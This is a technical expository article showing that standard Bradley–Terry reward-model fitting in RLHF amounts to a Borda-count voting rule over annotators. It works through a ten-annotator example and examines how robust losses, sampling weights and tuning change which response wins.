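# Which voting rule does a Bradley–Terry fit compute? Standard and robust fitting as ways of counting annotators' votes

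## Annotators' comparisons as votes, and three ways to count them

The Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons gives every item a score and uses the gap between two scores to predict how often people will choose one item over the other. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and developers of language models now use it to learn from human judgement. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A Bradley–Terry fit turns many such picks into one score per response, and developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

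Annotators often disagree, and a fit that gives each response a single score determines whose choices prevail. In that respect it works as a voting rule, with annotators as the voters and responses as the candidates. Researchers have also devised robust variants of the fit, which give less weight to choices that look like mistakes. Using a robust variant can change the voting rule and therefore which response wins.

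### From choices to shares

For one prompt and a fixed set of responses, the pairwise share p_ab is the fraction of annotators who prefer response a to response b. If nobody declares a tie, p_ba = 1 − p_ab. The margin M_ab = 2p_ab − 1 is then the share preferring a minus the share preferring b. Dissent means votes against the majority on a pair, whatever their cause.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, define the share as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to the other, so the concept applies even where each pair has only one rater. Some public datasets have several labels per pair, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts the labels in four of them (MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM) into observed shares. Annotation still differs from an ordinary election.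 Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that each annotator sees only a small part of the material and that the annotators may not represent the wider population. Annotation must also produce a function that scores responses nobody has compared.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, scores and shares obey

p_ab = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a share of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The formula can be derived by assuming that all annotators perceive the same underlying scores, each time with some random noise added, and choose whichever response looks better. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell-like curve, the result is the logistic function σ. On this account, two annotators choose differently because of the noise, not because they want different things.

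The model also restricts how shares on different pairs can relate. Since p_ab/(1 − p_ab) = e^(r_a − r_b), the odds of a over c must equal the odds of a over b multiplied by the odds of b over c. Human choices need not satisfy this restriction, but the model can still be fitted by maximum likelihood, which finds the scores r that maximize the sum of p_ab log σ(r_a − r_b) over all ordered pairs. These scores reproduce the shares if the shares satisfy the model, and otherwise only approximate them.

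That compromise is more than a technical matter, even though the fit is only meant to predict choices. Suppose one annotator ranks a above b and another ranks b above a. Scores for the two responses can put a higher, put b higher, or tie them, but they cannot reproduce both orders. Halpern and colleagues therefore describe reward modelling under real disagreement as a form of preference aggregation. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) extends the point to every objective used for learning from preferences, because each one implicitly defines a collective decision rule. The choice of objective then belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) also places the question of which people should give feedback in that field.

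### Ten annotators and three responses

A small example shows how much can hang on the rule. Its shares come from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, who used them to prove their Proposition 3.3: a Bradley–Terry fit can reverse a pair on which the majority and the average utility agree. The hypothetical utilities in their proof imply three rankings, in proportions that fit ten people exactly. Writing ≻ for "is better than":

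- six annotators hold a ≻ b ≻ c;
- three hold b ≻ c ≻ a;
- one holds c ≻ b ≻ a.

Six of the ten prefer a to b and the same six prefer a to c, while nine prefer b to c. So p_ab = 0.6, p_ac = 0.6 and p_bc = 0.9, with margins of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8.

| Response | Share against a | Share against b | Share against c | Sum of shares (Borda) | Majorities won (Copeland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2 |
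| b | 0.4 | – | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.1 | – | 0.5 | 0 |

No Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce these shares. The odds of a over b are 1.5 and the odds of b over c are 9, so under the model the odds of a over c must be 13.5. That is a share of 0.93, but the annotators' share was 0.6.

**Borda count** ranks each response by its average pairwise share against the others. With three responses, the average is half the sum in the table, so the sums give the same order, with b first at 1.3, a second at 1.2 and c last at 0.5. Voting theorists more often define the rule by points. With three candidates, each voter awards 2, 1 and 0 points, which gives b 13, a 12 and c 5. These totals are the table's sums multiplied by ten, because the points a voter gives a candidate equal the number of candidates that voter places below it, as explained in Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation*. Siththaranjan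 and colleagues report 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33 for a, b and c because they also count each response as tying with itself and divide by three, which leaves the order unchanged.

**The Copeland rule** ranks each response by how many others it beats by majority. Response a beats both b and c, b beats only c, and c beats neither, so the ranking is a, b, c. Some authors subtract defeats from victories, which here gives scores of 2, 0 and −2 and the same ranking. Response a is also the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other response by majority. The Marquis de Condorcet argued in the eighteenth century that such an alternative should win.

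**The Kemeny rule** returns the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual pairwise votes. Ten annotators judging three pairs cast 30 votes. The ranking a ≻ b ≻ c contradicts nine of them, four for b over a, four for c over a and one for c over b. The ranking b ≻ a ≻ c contradicts 11, six for a over b, four for c over a and one for c over b. The other four rankings contradict more, with 13 for b ≻ c ≻ a, 17 for a ≻ c ≻ b, 19 for c ≻ a ≻ b and 21 for c ≻ b ≻ a. Kemeny therefore ranks a first, as Copeland does. The two rules may disagree when majorities form a cycle, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a.

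Borda ranks b above a only because of the third response, c. In the direct comparison a leads b by 0.2, but b does better than a against c by 0.3, and Borda adds the two. Copeland counts only that a and b both beat c, not by how much. Both approaches are defensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces the dispute to Condorcet and his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda and reports that it is still unsettled. Those who would elect the Condorcet winner include Mathias Risse and Steven Brams, while those who side with Borda include Donald Saari and Michael Dummett.

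Condorcet's example from 1785 shows why Borda has defenders. Among 81 voters, A beats B by 41 votes to 40, yet B has 109 Borda points to A's 101. Saari argues for B by removing groups of voters whose rankings form a perfect circle, on the ground that their opinions cancel out. Among the 48 voters who remain, B leads A by 28 to 20. The ten annotators contain no such circle, so this argument doesn't support b. Also, a has more than a narrow majority, since six of the ten annotators rank it first.

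That last fact can't be recovered from the shares. Suppose instead that five annotators held a ≻ b ≻ c, one held b ≻ a ≻ c, three held b ≻ c ≻ a and one held c ≻ a ≻ b. All three shares would be the same, but only five annotators would put a first. Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and a Bradley–Terry fit can all be computed from the table of shares, but a rule that counts first choices can't.

The rules also disagree outside this hand-made case. *Differential Voting* (2026) simulated several kinds of electorate and found that Bradley–Terry fitting missed the Copeland winner when majorities formed cycles or were nearly tied, and that the fitted rankings were far from the Kemeny ranking throughout.

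### Two readings of the four dissenting votes

Four annotators chose b over a. What those votes mean depends on the purpose of voting, and Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, contrast two views of that purpose. In one, voters have different preferences, and the vote serves to find a compromise between them. In the other, some candidates really are better than others before anyone forms an opinion, so each vote is a noisy estimate of the truth and the count serves to recover it. On the preference reading, the four annotators want b and there is no error to correct, while on the error reading, a is the better response and they misjudged it or clicked the wrong button.

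Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example that suits the preference reading. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. The low-income students who wanted that information made no mistake in voting against the majority.

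The error reading goes back to Condorcet, who supposed that a voter orders any two candidates correctly with some fixed probability q above one half. If the 30 votes are independent, a ranking that contradicts k of them has likelihood q^(30−k) × (1 − q)^k. This likelihood falls as k rises, so the most likely ranking is the one that contradicts the fewest votes, which is Kemeny's. In the example, a ≻ b ≻ c is more likely than b ≻ a ≻ c by a factor of (q/(1 − q))², or about 5.4 if q is 0.7. H. Peyton Young established the general result some two centuries after Condorcet, as *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) recounts.

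Someone who believes that dissent is error need not choose a, however, because the winner depends on the assumed model of error. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that Borda count is also a maximum likelihood estimate, under a different model of how voters err.

Robust fitting starts from the assumption that disagreement between annotators is error. Much of the work concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on the comparisons with the same logistic loss and no separate reward model. *PORT* (2026) groups the robust variants of DPO into those that smooth the labels, those that filter the data and those that reweight the pairs, and presents all of them as remedies for noise. A textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), lists disagreement between annotators together with mistakes and flipped labels before it introduces a loss that corrects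 for flips. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) even treats an annotator's labels as corrupted when the annotator consistently prefers one particular model's outputs, whatever their quality, though this could also be seen as a matter of taste.

The error reading requires strong assumptions in this example. Suppose that flips occur at the same rate ε on every pair. Only one annotator in ten dissents on b against c, so ε can be at most 0.1. If the true share is p*, the observed share is (1 − ε)p* + ε(1 − p*), and solving for p* with ε = 0.1 raises p_ab only from 0.6 to 0.625. More than a third of annotators would still genuinely prefer b to a. For all four votes for b to be flips, the error rate on the pairs that involve a would have to be 0.4, twice the top of the range that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives for most real annotation.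 Error rates could plausibly differ between comparisons, since some pairs are harder to judge, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) builds its loss on that possibility. But such a model still assumes a true preference behind every flipped label.

Research on annotation has moved away from treating all disagreement as measurement error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) summarises work that also attributes it to ambiguous wording, differences of interpretation and plural values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some annotators answer without having any underlying preference, so their votes are neither mistaken reports of the truth nor preferences that should be counted. The four dissenting votes could be a mixture of all these. A Bradley–Terry fit cannot distinguish them, because error and difference of preference can produce identical vote shares. Separating them requires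 further evidence about the annotators or the task.

### An idealised setting

To isolate the voting rule from everything else that affects a trained reward model, theorists work with a simplified problem, which the derivations below also use until stated otherwise. In this problem, each response can receive any score, independently of the others, and every pair of responses is compared equally often. The data are also unlimited, so the observed shares equal the true ones and the ten annotators stand for a population split 60, 30 and 10 per cent.

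Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. A neural network computes scores from features of the text, so raising the score of one response also changes the scores of similar ones. Stanford notes that annotation pipelines may oversample some kinds of response, such as longer or more controversial ones, which changes the implicit rule. In the example, b leads because of the comparisons with c, and extra comparisons with c would enlarge that lead. Under the idealised conditions, though, the standard Bradley–Terry fit ranks the three responses exactly as Borda count does, with b first.

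## Deriving the rule that the standard fit computes

In the idealised setting, a Bradley–Terry fit chooses the scores r that maximise the log-likelihood

L(r) = Σ p_ab log σ(r_a − r_b),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses. The score r_a enters this sum twice for every opponent b, once through the votes that a wins and once through the votes that a loses. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so raising r_a changes those two terms at the rate

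p_ab [1 − σ(r_a − r_b)] − p_ba σ(r_a − r_b) = p_ab − σ(r_a − r_b),

where the simplification uses p_ba = 1 − p_ab. At the maximum these rates add up to zero over all opponents. For every response a, then,

Σ_b σ(r_a − r_b) = Σ_b p_ab.

The right-hand side is the sum of a's shares, which is its Borda count before averaging. The left-hand side is the model's prediction of that sum. The fit must therefore reproduce each response's total, although it can get every pair wrong.

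It remains to show that a higher total means a higher score. Let each response also meet itself and tie, which adds ½ to both sides. The left-hand side is then the value at t = r_a of the function

G(t) = Σ_b σ(t − r_b),

where b now runs over all responses, including a. This is one and the same function for every response, and it rises strictly with t because σ does. So a has a larger Borda count than b exactly when r_a is larger than r_b. Halpern and colleagues prove the result in this way, while Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that two scores are in the wrong order and derive a contradiction.

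The proof holds whether or not the shares obey the Bradley–Terry model. It requires that r_a can vary independently of the other scores, which is not true of a neural network's scores. It also requires the shares themselves, because reducing each pair to one majority label leads to a different rule.

### The fit for the ten annotators

For the ten annotators, the totals are 1.2 for a, 1.3 for b and 0.5 for c. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set r_c to 0. Solving the three equations numerically gives r_a = 1.03 and r_b = 1.17, which puts b first.

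| Pair | Annotators' share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| a over c | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| b over c | 0.90 | 0.76 |

Every fitted share is off by 0.14, but the totals are right because each response's two errors cancel. Response a, for example, loses 0.14 against b and gains 0.14 against c. With three responses, the errors always follow this pattern, because the only way to change the shares without changing any total is to shift the same amount around the cycle from a to b to c and back to a.

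A simulation in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) provides a further check. It used three alternatives whose majorities form the ranking a, b, c, and drew the three majority shares at random between 0.5 and 1. The Bradley–Terry fit departed from the majority ranking in 16.6 per cent of cases. If the fit is Borda count, Borda should depart from that ranking about as often. Borda puts b above a when M_bc > 2M_ab + M_ac, and c above b when M_ab > 2M_bc + M_ac. With margins spread evenly between 0 and 1, each of these has probability 1/12, and they can't both happen, so Borda departs from the majority ranking in one sixth of cases, or 16.7 per cent.

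### Penalties and unanimous votes

Developers often add an L2 penalty, which subtracts (λ/2) Σ r_a² from the log-likelihood and so discourages large scores. The condition at the maximum becomes

Σ_b σ(r_a − r_b) + λr_a = Σ_b p_ab.

After we add each response's tie with itself, the left-hand side is G(t) + λt at t = r_a. This function is increasing and is the same for every response, so the order is still Borda's, whatever the size of λ. Siththaranjan and colleagues state their theorem for this penalised fit.

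A very strong penalty makes the connection clearer. It pushes all scores towards zero, where σ is close to ½, and with m responses the condition reduces to r_a ≈ (Σ_b p_ab − (m − 1)/2)/λ. The three scores in the example approach 0.2/λ, 0.3/λ and −0.5/λ, which are proportional to the sums of the margins, 0.4, 0.6 and −1. *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* calls this sum the symmetric Borda score and shows that it differs from the usual Borda points only by a scale factor and a constant.

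Without a penalty, there may be no finite solution. Suppose six annotators hold a ≻ b ≻ c and the other four hold b ≻ a ≻ c. Nobody prefers c to anything, so lowering r_c always improves the likelihood, and r_c has no finite best value. The gap between a and b still converges to log 1.5, or about 0.41. Lester Ford gave the exact condition in 1957, and Glickman restates it in *Introductory note to 1928*: however the items are split into two groups, some item in the second group must have beaten some item in the first. Noothigattu and colleagues extend this to data in which some pairs are never compared. A finite fit then exists if the condition holds within every set of items linked by comparisons, and it is unique up to a constant if there is only one such set.

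Unanimity on a single pair does not by itself make the scores infinite. If the tenth annotator switched from c ≻ b ≻ a to b ≻ c ≻ a, all ten would prefer b to c. But some would still prefer c to a, and some a to b, so every group of responses would lose at least one comparison to the rest, and the scores would stay finite. When the condition fails, any positive λ keeps the scores finite, and so does a Bayesian prior on them, as Glickman points out.

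### From chess tournaments to human feedback

This result predates the name "Bradley–Terry". In *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, Zermelo (1929) set out to rate chess players who had not all met equally often. He gave each player i a strength u_i and let the probability of i beating j be u_i/(u_i + u_j). Substituting u_i = e^(r_i), where r_i is player i's score, gives the Bradley–Terry formula. According to Glickman, Zermelo also proved that when every player meets every other equally often, ranking by total points gives the same order as ranking by fitted strength.

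Bradley and Terry found the same model in 1952, apparently without knowing of the earlier work, and Ford derived the result about rankings again in 1957. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of totals through all three and later restatements by Henry Daniels in 1969 and Thomas Jech in 1983. They add that each of these authors assumed that the probabilities came from a Bradley–Terry model. That assumption suits players with a true strength better than voters with different tastes. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, by Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), makes the connection to voting explicit, and Halpern and colleagues credit it with the statement closest to their own theorem.

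According to Glickman, Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber showed in 1963 that, among models that predict choices from score differences, only the Bradley–Terry model always ranks by total score. Changing the fit by replacing the logistic function therefore removes that guarantee. The simulation by Noothigattu and colleagues is consistent with this. On the same kind of random shares, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which replaces the logistic function with the cumulative normal curve, missed the majority ranking in 17.8 per cent of cases, whereas Borda count would have missed it in 16.7 per cent.

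### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the theorem to human feedback in 2023. They define hidden context as any information that affects annotators' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. A response a has utility u(a, z), where z is a variable representing the hidden context, and p_ab is the probability, over random draws of z, that u(a, z) exceeds u(b, z), with ties counting half. Because z isn't an input to the fit, each response gets a single score, and by the theorem the fit combines the different values of z by Borda count.

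In the example with ten annotators, z is which annotator is answering. It can also be the day of the week, the instruction an annotator was following, or a random slip of judgement, so the theorem holds on both readings of dissent.

The same researchers tested this on artificial data. The alternatives were the numbers from 0 to 1, and z was 0 or 1, decided by a coin flip. An alternative a below 0.8 had utility a regardless of z. An alternative a of 0.8 or more had utility 2az, which is either 0 or 2a. The average utility of every alternative a is therefore a, so ranking by average utility would put 1 at the top. In their plot, the learned scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from the average utility.

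The size of that departure follows from the definitions. An alternative a below 0.8 beats everything smaller than itself and beats the alternatives above 0.8 half the time, so its Borda count is a + 0.1. An alternative above 0.8 beats a fraction a of the range when the coin shows 1. When the coin shows 0, it ties with the others above 0.8 and loses to the rest, for a score of 0.1. Averaging the two gives a Borda count of a/2 + 0.05. The count therefore rises to 0.9 as a approaches 0.8, drops to 0.45, and then rises to only 0.55 at a = 1. The alternative with the highest average utility has the same Borda count as a = 0.45.

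A second experiment used a language model and HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The prompts in the two parts differed enough to reveal the objective, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness alone preferred the harmful response in 52.4 per cent of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness alone in 3.7 per cent, and the one trained on both in 25.1 per cent. These results are good evidence that hidden context matters in practice, but weak evidence for Borda count in particular, since many ways of combining two objectives would give a figure between those of the single-objective models.

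### The choice of opponents

Everything so far assumed that annotators compare all pairs equally often. Suppose instead that developers draw the two responses in each comparison independently, and that response b comes up with probability w_b. Each pair then enters the likelihood with weight w_a w_b. The factor w_a is common to all the terms for a and cancels, which leaves

Σ_b w_b σ(r_a − r_b) = Σ_b w_b p_ab.

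A response drawn against itself counts as a tie. The function on the left is still increasing and the same for every response, so the earlier argument holds. The fit ranks responses by their chance of beating a randomly drawn opponent, which is how Halpern and colleagues state the theorem.

The draw can decide the winner. In the example, the weighted count of a minus that of b is

0.1w_a + 0.1w_b − 0.3w_c.

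Since the weights add up to 1, a comes first whenever w_c is below one quarter. With equal weights, w_c is one third and b wins. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, a wins, with a count of 0.56 against 0.54 for b and 0.30 for c. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, and the winner changes only because the developers show them c less often.

Such a change can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a language model produces one paraphrase of a and one of b, annotators are indifferent between each response and its paraphrase, and developers sample all five responses equally. Then a and its paraphrase have a combined weight of 0.4, b and its paraphrase also have 0.4, and c has 0.2, which are the weights that put a first. Candidate responses usually come from a language model, which tends to produce many versions of a few answers, so the number of versions can influence the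 result as much as the votes do.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and co-authors. It represents responses as points in a space and weights each one by the size of the region nearer to it than to any other response. Near-copies divide the weight of the region they share. If the shares vary smoothly across the space, a fit with these weights and an L2 penalty is provably stable when someone adds a near-copy. The developer must still choose how to measure similarity in the space, and that choice affects how much each opponent counts and perhaps which response wins.

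### Unequal numbers of comparisons

Annotation projects rarely produce a clean random draw. If n_ab is the number of comparisons between a and b, the condition at the maximum is

Σ_b n_ab σ(r_a − r_b) = Σ_b n_ab p_ab.

The fit now reproduces each response's number of wins. But the left-hand side has different weights for different responses, so a single increasing function no longer applies to all of them, and the proof of the Borda order fails.

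Noothigattu and colleagues give an example close to the ten annotators. Response a wins three of five comparisons with b and three of five with c, while b wins ten of eleven against c. The majorities rank a first, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranks b first, with scores of 0 for a, 0.316 for b and −1.256 for c. The proof depends on comparing some pairs more often than others, as Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) observe in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, but the failure doesn't, since b also beats a in the equally sampled fit above. The extra comparisons between b and c mainly widen b's lead, from 0.15 to 0.32. The fit still ranks the responses by their average shares, which are 0.60 for a, 0.65 for b and 0.25 for c, so it agrees with Borda even though it disagrees with the majorities.

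Other comparison counts can make the fit rank the items differently from Borda. Suppose the ten annotators' shares stay the same, but a and b are compared k times as often as each other pair. If a and b had equal scores, matching c's total would require a fitted share of 0.75 for each of them over c. The derivative for a's score would then be 0.1k − 0.15, and the derivative for b's would be its negative. When k exceeds 1.5, raising a's score and lowering b's therefore improves the fit. At k = 2, the fit ranks a first, with a score 0.08 above b's, while the Borda count of the same shares still favours b.

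With three responses, this reduces to the previous case, because weights can always be chosen so that the products w_a w_b, w_a w_c and w_b w_c are in proportion to any three positive counts n_ab, n_ac and n_bc. For example, counts of 2, 1 and 1 correspond to weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The fit is therefore still a Borda count, but with opponents weighted unequally. With a fourth response d, such weights exist only if n_ab n_cd = n_ac n_bd = n_ad n_bc, and there is no reason to expect that in ordinary annotation.

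When some pairs are never compared, the fit can produce rankings that no rule based on counting points would allow. In another example by Noothigattu and colleagues, a beats c in 6 of 10 comparisons, c beats b in 100 of 101, and nobody compares a with b. Scores can match both shares exactly, so the fit puts a above c by log 1.5, even though c won 94 per cent of its comparisons and a won only 60 per cent. In a second dataset, a again beats c by 6 to 4, b beats a in 100 of 101 comparisons, and nobody compares b with c. The fit ranks a above c here too, but when the two datasets are pooled, it ranks c above a. A rule that ranks by points could never reverse an order on which both datasets agree, because points add up when datasets merge.

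This reversal makes statistical sense because the pooled data strongly support c over b and b over a, which outweighs a's lead of 12 votes to 8 over c. But when the fit is used as a voting rule, the winner depends partly on the collection plan, so a developer who knows only the shares can't tell which response will come first.

### From scores to a tuned model

A score matters to users only through what the language model does with it. In the usual setup, tuning rewards high scores and penalises departure from the base model, the version that existed before tuning. If π(y) is the probability that the tuned model gives response y and π₀(y) the probability under the base model, tuning maximises

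Σ_y π(y) r_y − (1/β) Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the tuned model has moved. A larger β means a weaker penalty, although many papers use the letter for the inverse. If tuning can set each probability freely, subject to their adding up to 1, then at the maximum the derivative with respect to π(y) is the same constant for every y. It follows that

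log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = βr_y + constant.

The ratio of new to old probability therefore rises with the score, so tuning raises the probability of the responses with the highest Borda counts by the largest factor. Direct preference optimization replaces the score in the logistic loss with the log of this ratio, divided by β. If the probabilities can be chosen freely, it leads to the same order.

The order applies to the ratios, not to the probabilities themselves. Suppose the base model produces a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the scores come from the equally sampled fit.

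| Response | Score | Before tuning | After tuning, β = 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.03 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 1.09 |
| b | 1.17 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.26 |
| c | 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

Tuning promotes b the most, but a remains the most common response until β exceeds about 3.5. With strong tuning, at β = 20, the model gives b about 92 per cent of the time, although b's score in the count is only 0.15 higher than a's.

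The base model can also affect the scores if it supplies the responses that annotators compare. It would then produce c with probability 0.2, which is below one quarter, so a would have the highest score from the first round. Even if the first round sampled all pairs equally and ranked b first, the tuned model at β = 1 would produce c only 8 per cent of the time. A second round of comparisons drawn from that model, with the same annotators and preferences, would rank a first.

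## Reading the voting rule from the loss function

The Bradley–Terry fit leads to Borda count because of one property of its loss function, which several other losses used to train language models share. A loss ℓ(d) is the penalty for one vote when the annotator's preferred response scores d points higher than the other. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) defines a loss-based voting rule as one that outputs the scores with the smallest total loss over all votes. Maximising the Bradley–Terry likelihood is the same as minimising the logistic loss, ℓ(d) = −log σ(d) = log(1 + e^(−d)). Other losses can give other rules, which a short calculation usually identifies.

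### The even and odd parts of a loss

Take one pair with score gap d = r_a − r_b. Votes for a cost ℓ(d) each and votes for b cost ℓ(−d) each. Now split the loss into an even part, which stays the same when the gap changes sign, and an odd part, which changes sign with it:

E(d) = (ℓ(d) + ℓ(−d))/2 and O(d) = (ℓ(d) − ℓ(−d))/2.

Then ℓ(d) = E(d) + O(d) and ℓ(−d) = E(d) − O(d), so the average loss on the pair is

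p_ab ℓ(d) + (1 − p_ab) ℓ(−d) = E(d) + M_ab O(d).

The votes affect only the second term, the odd part, which rewards a gap in the direction of the majority in proportion to the margin. The even part penalises a gap equally in both directions and usually keeps the scores from drifting apart.

| Loss | ℓ(d) | Even part | Odd part | Rule with free scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry, DPO) | log(1 + e^(−d)) | log(e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2)) | −d/2 | Borda |
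| Squared, used in identity preference optimization (IPO) | (d − ½)² | d² + ¼ | −d | Borda |
| Logistic with label smoothing at rate ε | (1 − ε)ℓ(d) + εℓ(−d), with ℓ logistic | as for logistic | −(1 − 2ε)d/2 | Borda |
| Logistic corrected for flips at rate ε | [(1 − ε)ℓ(d) − εℓ(−d)]/(1 − 2ε), with ℓ logistic | as for logistic | −d/(2(1 − 2ε)) | Borda |
| Exponential | e^(−d) | (e^d + e^(−d))/2 | −(e^d − e^(−d))/2 | Close to Borda |
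| Sigmoid | σ(−d) | ½ | ½ − σ(d) | Kemeny, as a limit |

### Why a linear odd part gives Borda count

Suppose that O(d) = −cd for some positive c. Adding up the second term over all pairs gives

−c Σ M_ab (r_a − r_b) = −c Σ_a r_a B_a, where B_a = Σ_b M_ab.

B_a is a's symmetric Borda score, the sum of its margins. In the example, the votes affect the fit only through these three sums, which are 0.4 for a, 0.6 for b and −1 for c.

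The fitted scores must follow the order of the Borda counts. If B_b is larger than B_a but a has the higher score, exchanging the two scores lowers the linear term by c(B_b − B_a)(r_a − r_b). The total of the even parts, E, stays the same because the set of gaps does not change, so the original scores did not minimize the loss. If E is smooth, a and b cannot tie either, because raising b slightly and lowering a by the same amount would reduce the linear term while leaving E unchanged to first order. If E is also strictly convex, the minimum is unique up to a constant, and responses with equal Borda counts get equal scores.

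The perceptron loss, max(0, −d), shows why smoothness matters. Its odd part is also linear, but its even part, |d|/2, has a kink at zero. Because no margin exceeds 1, any gap between scores raises the even part of the loss by at least as much as it lowers the odd part. Giving all responses equal scores therefore minimizes the loss, so the fit need not rank them at all.

Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016), in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness*, published the same decomposition for classification in general. They call these losses linear-odd and prove that, for linear models, the total loss depends on the labels only through a single vector, the average of each input multiplied by its label. A comparison of a with b fits their setting if its input is a vector with 1 in a's place, −1 in b's place and 0 elsewhere. If all pairs are sampled equally often,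 the entries of the average vector are the sums B_a, up to a common factor.

Two groups of annotators with different majorities can therefore produce identical scores. Suppose that, of 30 annotators, 14 prefer a to b, 22 prefer a to c and 23 prefer b to c. A majority now prefers b to a, but the summed shares are still 1.2, 1.3 and 0.5, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives this group the same scores as the ten annotators, most of whom prefer a to b.

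The decomposition also explains Bühlmann and Huber's result that only the Bradley–Terry model always ranks by total score. If a model predicts the share F(d), its log-likelihood loss is −log F(d), and the odd part is −½ log[F(d)/(1 − F(d))]. This is linear only if the log-odds are proportional to d, so F must be logistic. But a loss need not come from a model of how people vote. The squared loss keeps the Borda order without such a model.

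### Squared loss and identity preference optimization

With the loss (d − 1)², the fitted scores are r_a = B_a/m for m responses, if the scores sum to zero. In the example they are 0.13, 0.20 and −0.33. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, use least squares this way to extend Borda count to data with missing comparisons. They split the margins into a part that score differences can reproduce and a remainder that runs in cycles. For the ten annotators, the fitted margins are −0.07 for a over b, 0.47 for a over c and 0.53 for b over c, which leaves 0.27 on each step of the cycle from a to b to c and back to a. Discarding that remainder reverses a's lead over b. Jiang and colleagues caution that such cyclic parts may be a real feature of the preferences, not noise.

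The same squared loss leads to Kemeny if each gap must be 1 or −1, depending on the order of the two responses. The squared terms are then constant, so minimising the loss means maximising the total of the margins that the ranking agrees with. The two rules differ only in whether the fit can choose the sizes of the gaps as well as their signs.

IPO applies the squared loss to a language model directly. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced it because DPO can overfit when votes are unanimous. If everyone prefers y to y′, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite gap, and the penalty for leaving the base model then has no effect, however strong it is. A true share of 0.8 can easily look like unanimity when only a few people have voted. IPO replaces the score with the response's average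 pairwise share against responses drawn from the sampling distribution, and at the optimum

log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = β × (average share of y) + constant.

That average is the Borda count. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) also gives it as the reward that IPO implicitly maximises. IPO drops the Bradley–Terry assumption about how people choose but still ranks the responses in the same order.

The strength of the effect does change. With the base model from the earlier tuning example, IPO at β = 20 raises b to 54 per cent, while tuning on the Bradley–Terry scores raised it to about 92 per cent. Under IPO, no response can gain more than a factor of e^β over another, even if the vote is unanimous.

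### Smoothing labels and correcting for flips

In the DPO variant of label smoothing, a vote for a counts as 1 − ε of a vote for a and ε of a vote for b. This leaves the even part of the loss unchanged and multiplies the odd part by 1 − 2ε.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) argues that smoothing biases the fit and proposes a correction in the opposite direction. If annotators' choices flip at random with probability ε, every margin shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε, as *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) states for classification. The corrected loss subtracts some of the loss for the opposite vote and divides by 1 − 2ε. This multiplies the odd part of the loss by 1/(1 − 2ε), which cancels the shrinkage, so the corrected loss on the flipped votes equals, on average, the original loss on the unflipped votes.

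Both methods multiply all Borda sums by the same positive number. With ε = 0.1, the fits for the ten annotators are as follows.

| Fit | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Lead of b over a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Standard | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Flip correction | 1.37 | 1.57 | 0 | 0.19 |

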